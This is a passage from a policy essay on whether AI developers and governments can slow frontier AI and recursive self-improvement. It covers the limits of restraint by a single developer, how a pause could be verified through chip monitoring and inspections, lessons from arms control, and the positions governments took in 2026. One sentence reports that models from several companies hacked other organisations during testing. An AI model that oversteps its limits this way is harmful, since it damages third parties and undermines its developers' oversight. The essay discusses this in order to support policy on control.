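The main objection to slowing down alone is that a less careful developer may take the lead. Favaro and Clark made this point about a pause by one company. Investors add to the pressure. In September, Martin wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. Shares in AI companies fell in the week after Amodei's first essay. A chief executive who wants to slow down may have trouble persuading shareholders to pay for it.

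The objection also has a national version. In a paper published in May 2026, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. On this view, if only Americans slowed down, the Chinese government would gain that influence.

Supporters of restraint reply that even one company can allow more time for safety work, set a norm for others, and show good faith. How much this reduces the danger depends on whether each company's risk adds to the total. With two companies, one's restraint halves the expected damage if their risks add together and the other starts anyway, but changes nothing if the risks do not add. A company's poor security is mostly its own risk, so it adds to the total. A flaw in a training method that every company uses is a shared risk, so one company's abstention does less good.

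The incidents of 2026 could support either answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their models hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. The companies may share a flaw in how they train agents, or each may have been careless about its tests.

There is little evidence that restraint sets an example. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei within a day of his September essay, but agreeing in public is much easier than delaying a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed work since, but neither was clearly copying the other.

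A developer that slows down alone can delay by no more than its lead before the next developer catches up, assuming that the follower keeps up its pace. Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are a few months apart and 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer six months ahead could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year. Working at half speed would keep it ahead for longer, but either way it would end up six months behind its original schedule.

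An American slowdown could therefore delay development by 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A single company has much less time. If its lead is three months, a complete stop would use up half of it in six weeks and all of it in 90 days. Anthropic's actual delay uses up less of its lead than a complete stop would, because its smaller-scale research continues.

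Followers may not keep up their pace, though. Some of their progress comes from copying the leader, so they might slow down when there is less to copy. They also need chips, and according to an analysis that Anthropic cites, the Chinese company Huawei will have only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The Decoder reports that Chinese developers are still close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to chip smuggling and the use of American hardware in foreign data centres. If so, the United States could extend its lead by closing these routes, even while its own companies slowed down.

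ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes Anthropic's assumption that a short period before the arrival of transformative AI will decide the whole competition, and notes that Amodei made a similar argument in January 2025. Losing a lead of several months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion is close, but would be unwelcome rather than disastrous if the competition lasts for decades. The people who most fear an explosion therefore have the strongest reason both to want restraint and to fear practising it alone.

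Unilateral restraint seems feasible for a round of security repairs or a longer period of testing, but it can't last through several years of alignment research unless rivals join in.

### Checking that others have stopped

Senior people at rival developers have already asked for help in making joint restraint possible, in the July open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). Clark reports that the think tank IFP has since proposed 23 policies on automated AI research, including faster work on verification technology.

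Longer pauses are harder to arrange, as well as more expensive, because a pause would have to include every developer that could take the lead before it ended. On Amodei's figures, the leading American companies might be enough for a few months, but a pause of more than a year would need the Chinese developers too. An even longer pause would also need companies that are now far behind and anyone who owns enough chips to rent to them.

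The parties would also need a trigger that outsiders can measure. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would be a poor choice at present, because METR's interval for Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and two honest evaluators could disagree about whether the company had reached 2. A test of what a model can do by itself would be clearer, provided someone other than the company ran it. Deciding when to end the pause raises a similar problem. A fixed date is easy to check but may arrive too soon, and a vague condition gives a company a reason not to sign if it expects endless argument over whether the condition has been met.

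The hardest part of verifying restraint is detecting hidden training. A hundred thousand AI chips drawing about a kilowatt each use about 100 megawatts, which is difficult to conceal from satellites and electricity companies. But finding the building does not reveal whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model. During pretraining, thousands of chips usually exchange data constantly, and network monitors might recognise that pattern. Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because the model spends much of its time generating text, as it does when serving customers. Experiments with new algorithms may need only a small fraction of a company's chips.

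One possible answer is to build monitoring into chips, so that they keep a record of their work that their owners can't alter. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification now, so that a later agreement can include both China and the United States. Each side would have to believe that the monitoring would expose cheating without exposing its own secrets. Chinese-made chips would need the monitoring too. Embedded evaluators can also gather evidence by asking questions, and employees can report a secret project.

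Verification need not be perfect. In the stag hunt with *d* = 3/2, a player should refrain if the chance that its rival has started is below a third. Suppose the player initially puts that chance at 60 per cent. If inspectors who would catch half of all secret programmes find nothing, the chance falls to 43 per cent, which is still too high. If they would catch 80 per cent, it falls to 23 per cent, and restraint becomes the better choice. The inspectors have to catch more than two-thirds of secret programmes, or fewer if the prospect of inspection deters some cheating.

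*Racing to Ruin* finds that, at moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can undo an agreement to stop early. If each company can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each has a reason to wait and stop second. A larger improvement restores the agreement, because companies no longer gain from cheating once detection is fast enough. Negotiators could reduce the problem by having everyone stop on the same day.

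### What arms control can teach

Clark sees many parallels with nuclear arms control, in which rivals who distrusted each other still agreed to limits and inspections. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles let each side send inspectors to the other's bases, which is a useful precedent for embedded evaluators.

But missiles are large enough for inspectors to count, and a destroyed missile stays destroyed, whereas anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them in secret. Foreign instruments can also detect the ground shaking from a nuclear test, while a better training algorithm produces no such signal. Governments control nuclear weapons, but private companies own most of the computers that an AI agreement would cover and earn money by running them.

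The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer comparison, because the laboratories that make vaccines can also make weapons. The convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. A promise to stop RSI would have the same weakness if there were no way to check compliance.

A further difficulty is that agreements take time to negotiate. The first American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons took about two and a half years to produce an agreement, from November 1969 to May 1972. That is more than twice as long as the largest lead in Amodei's estimate. Negotiators who waited for clear evidence of an intelligence explosion before starting would probably finish too late.

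### Where governments stand

Many governments now want international oversight of AI, but few have asked for a slowdown. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement he had launched with Norway's prime minister. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, as well as the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

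They ask companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The statement says that AI must remain under human control but does not mention recursive self-improvement (RSI). Testing before release would not cover models that companies use only internally. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for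 global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

The US government has refused to slow its companies. In September, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, as NDTV Profit reported. The American government's AI testing centre might one day have to verify a pause, and its budget is very small for that job. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

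The United States has nevertheless begun talks with China. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before the two presidents met again, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue should help the countries share good practice in testing advanced models and warn each other of serious incidents (*Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Mint).

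Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a Chinese state media report. The next day Trump announced that they would create "joint guardrails", a clear change from his position in September. He did not say what these would be or when they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)).

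The most specific result concerns weapons. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement would not affect the competition over AI and that American companies needed to keep their lead. A country could honor the agreement while letting its companies automate all their AI research.

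Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Such restrictions may let American companies slow down for longer without losing their lead. They also give China a reason to build chips that outsiders can't monitor, and to suspect that any American offer of a joint pause is meant to keep China behind.

Britain did not sign the September statement at its launch, but has since gone further than most governments in warning about RSI. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the prospect of AI building better models without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that the world was at a "tipping point". The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable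 proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. Taken literally, the first guardrail would rule out any RSI that people could not follow, but Burnham has not proposed a pause or a speed limit.

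The G20 includes both the United States and China, which is an advantage. But Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, about a year after his warning. That wait is as long as Amodei's highest estimate of the American lead. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the year of negotiation would bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate.
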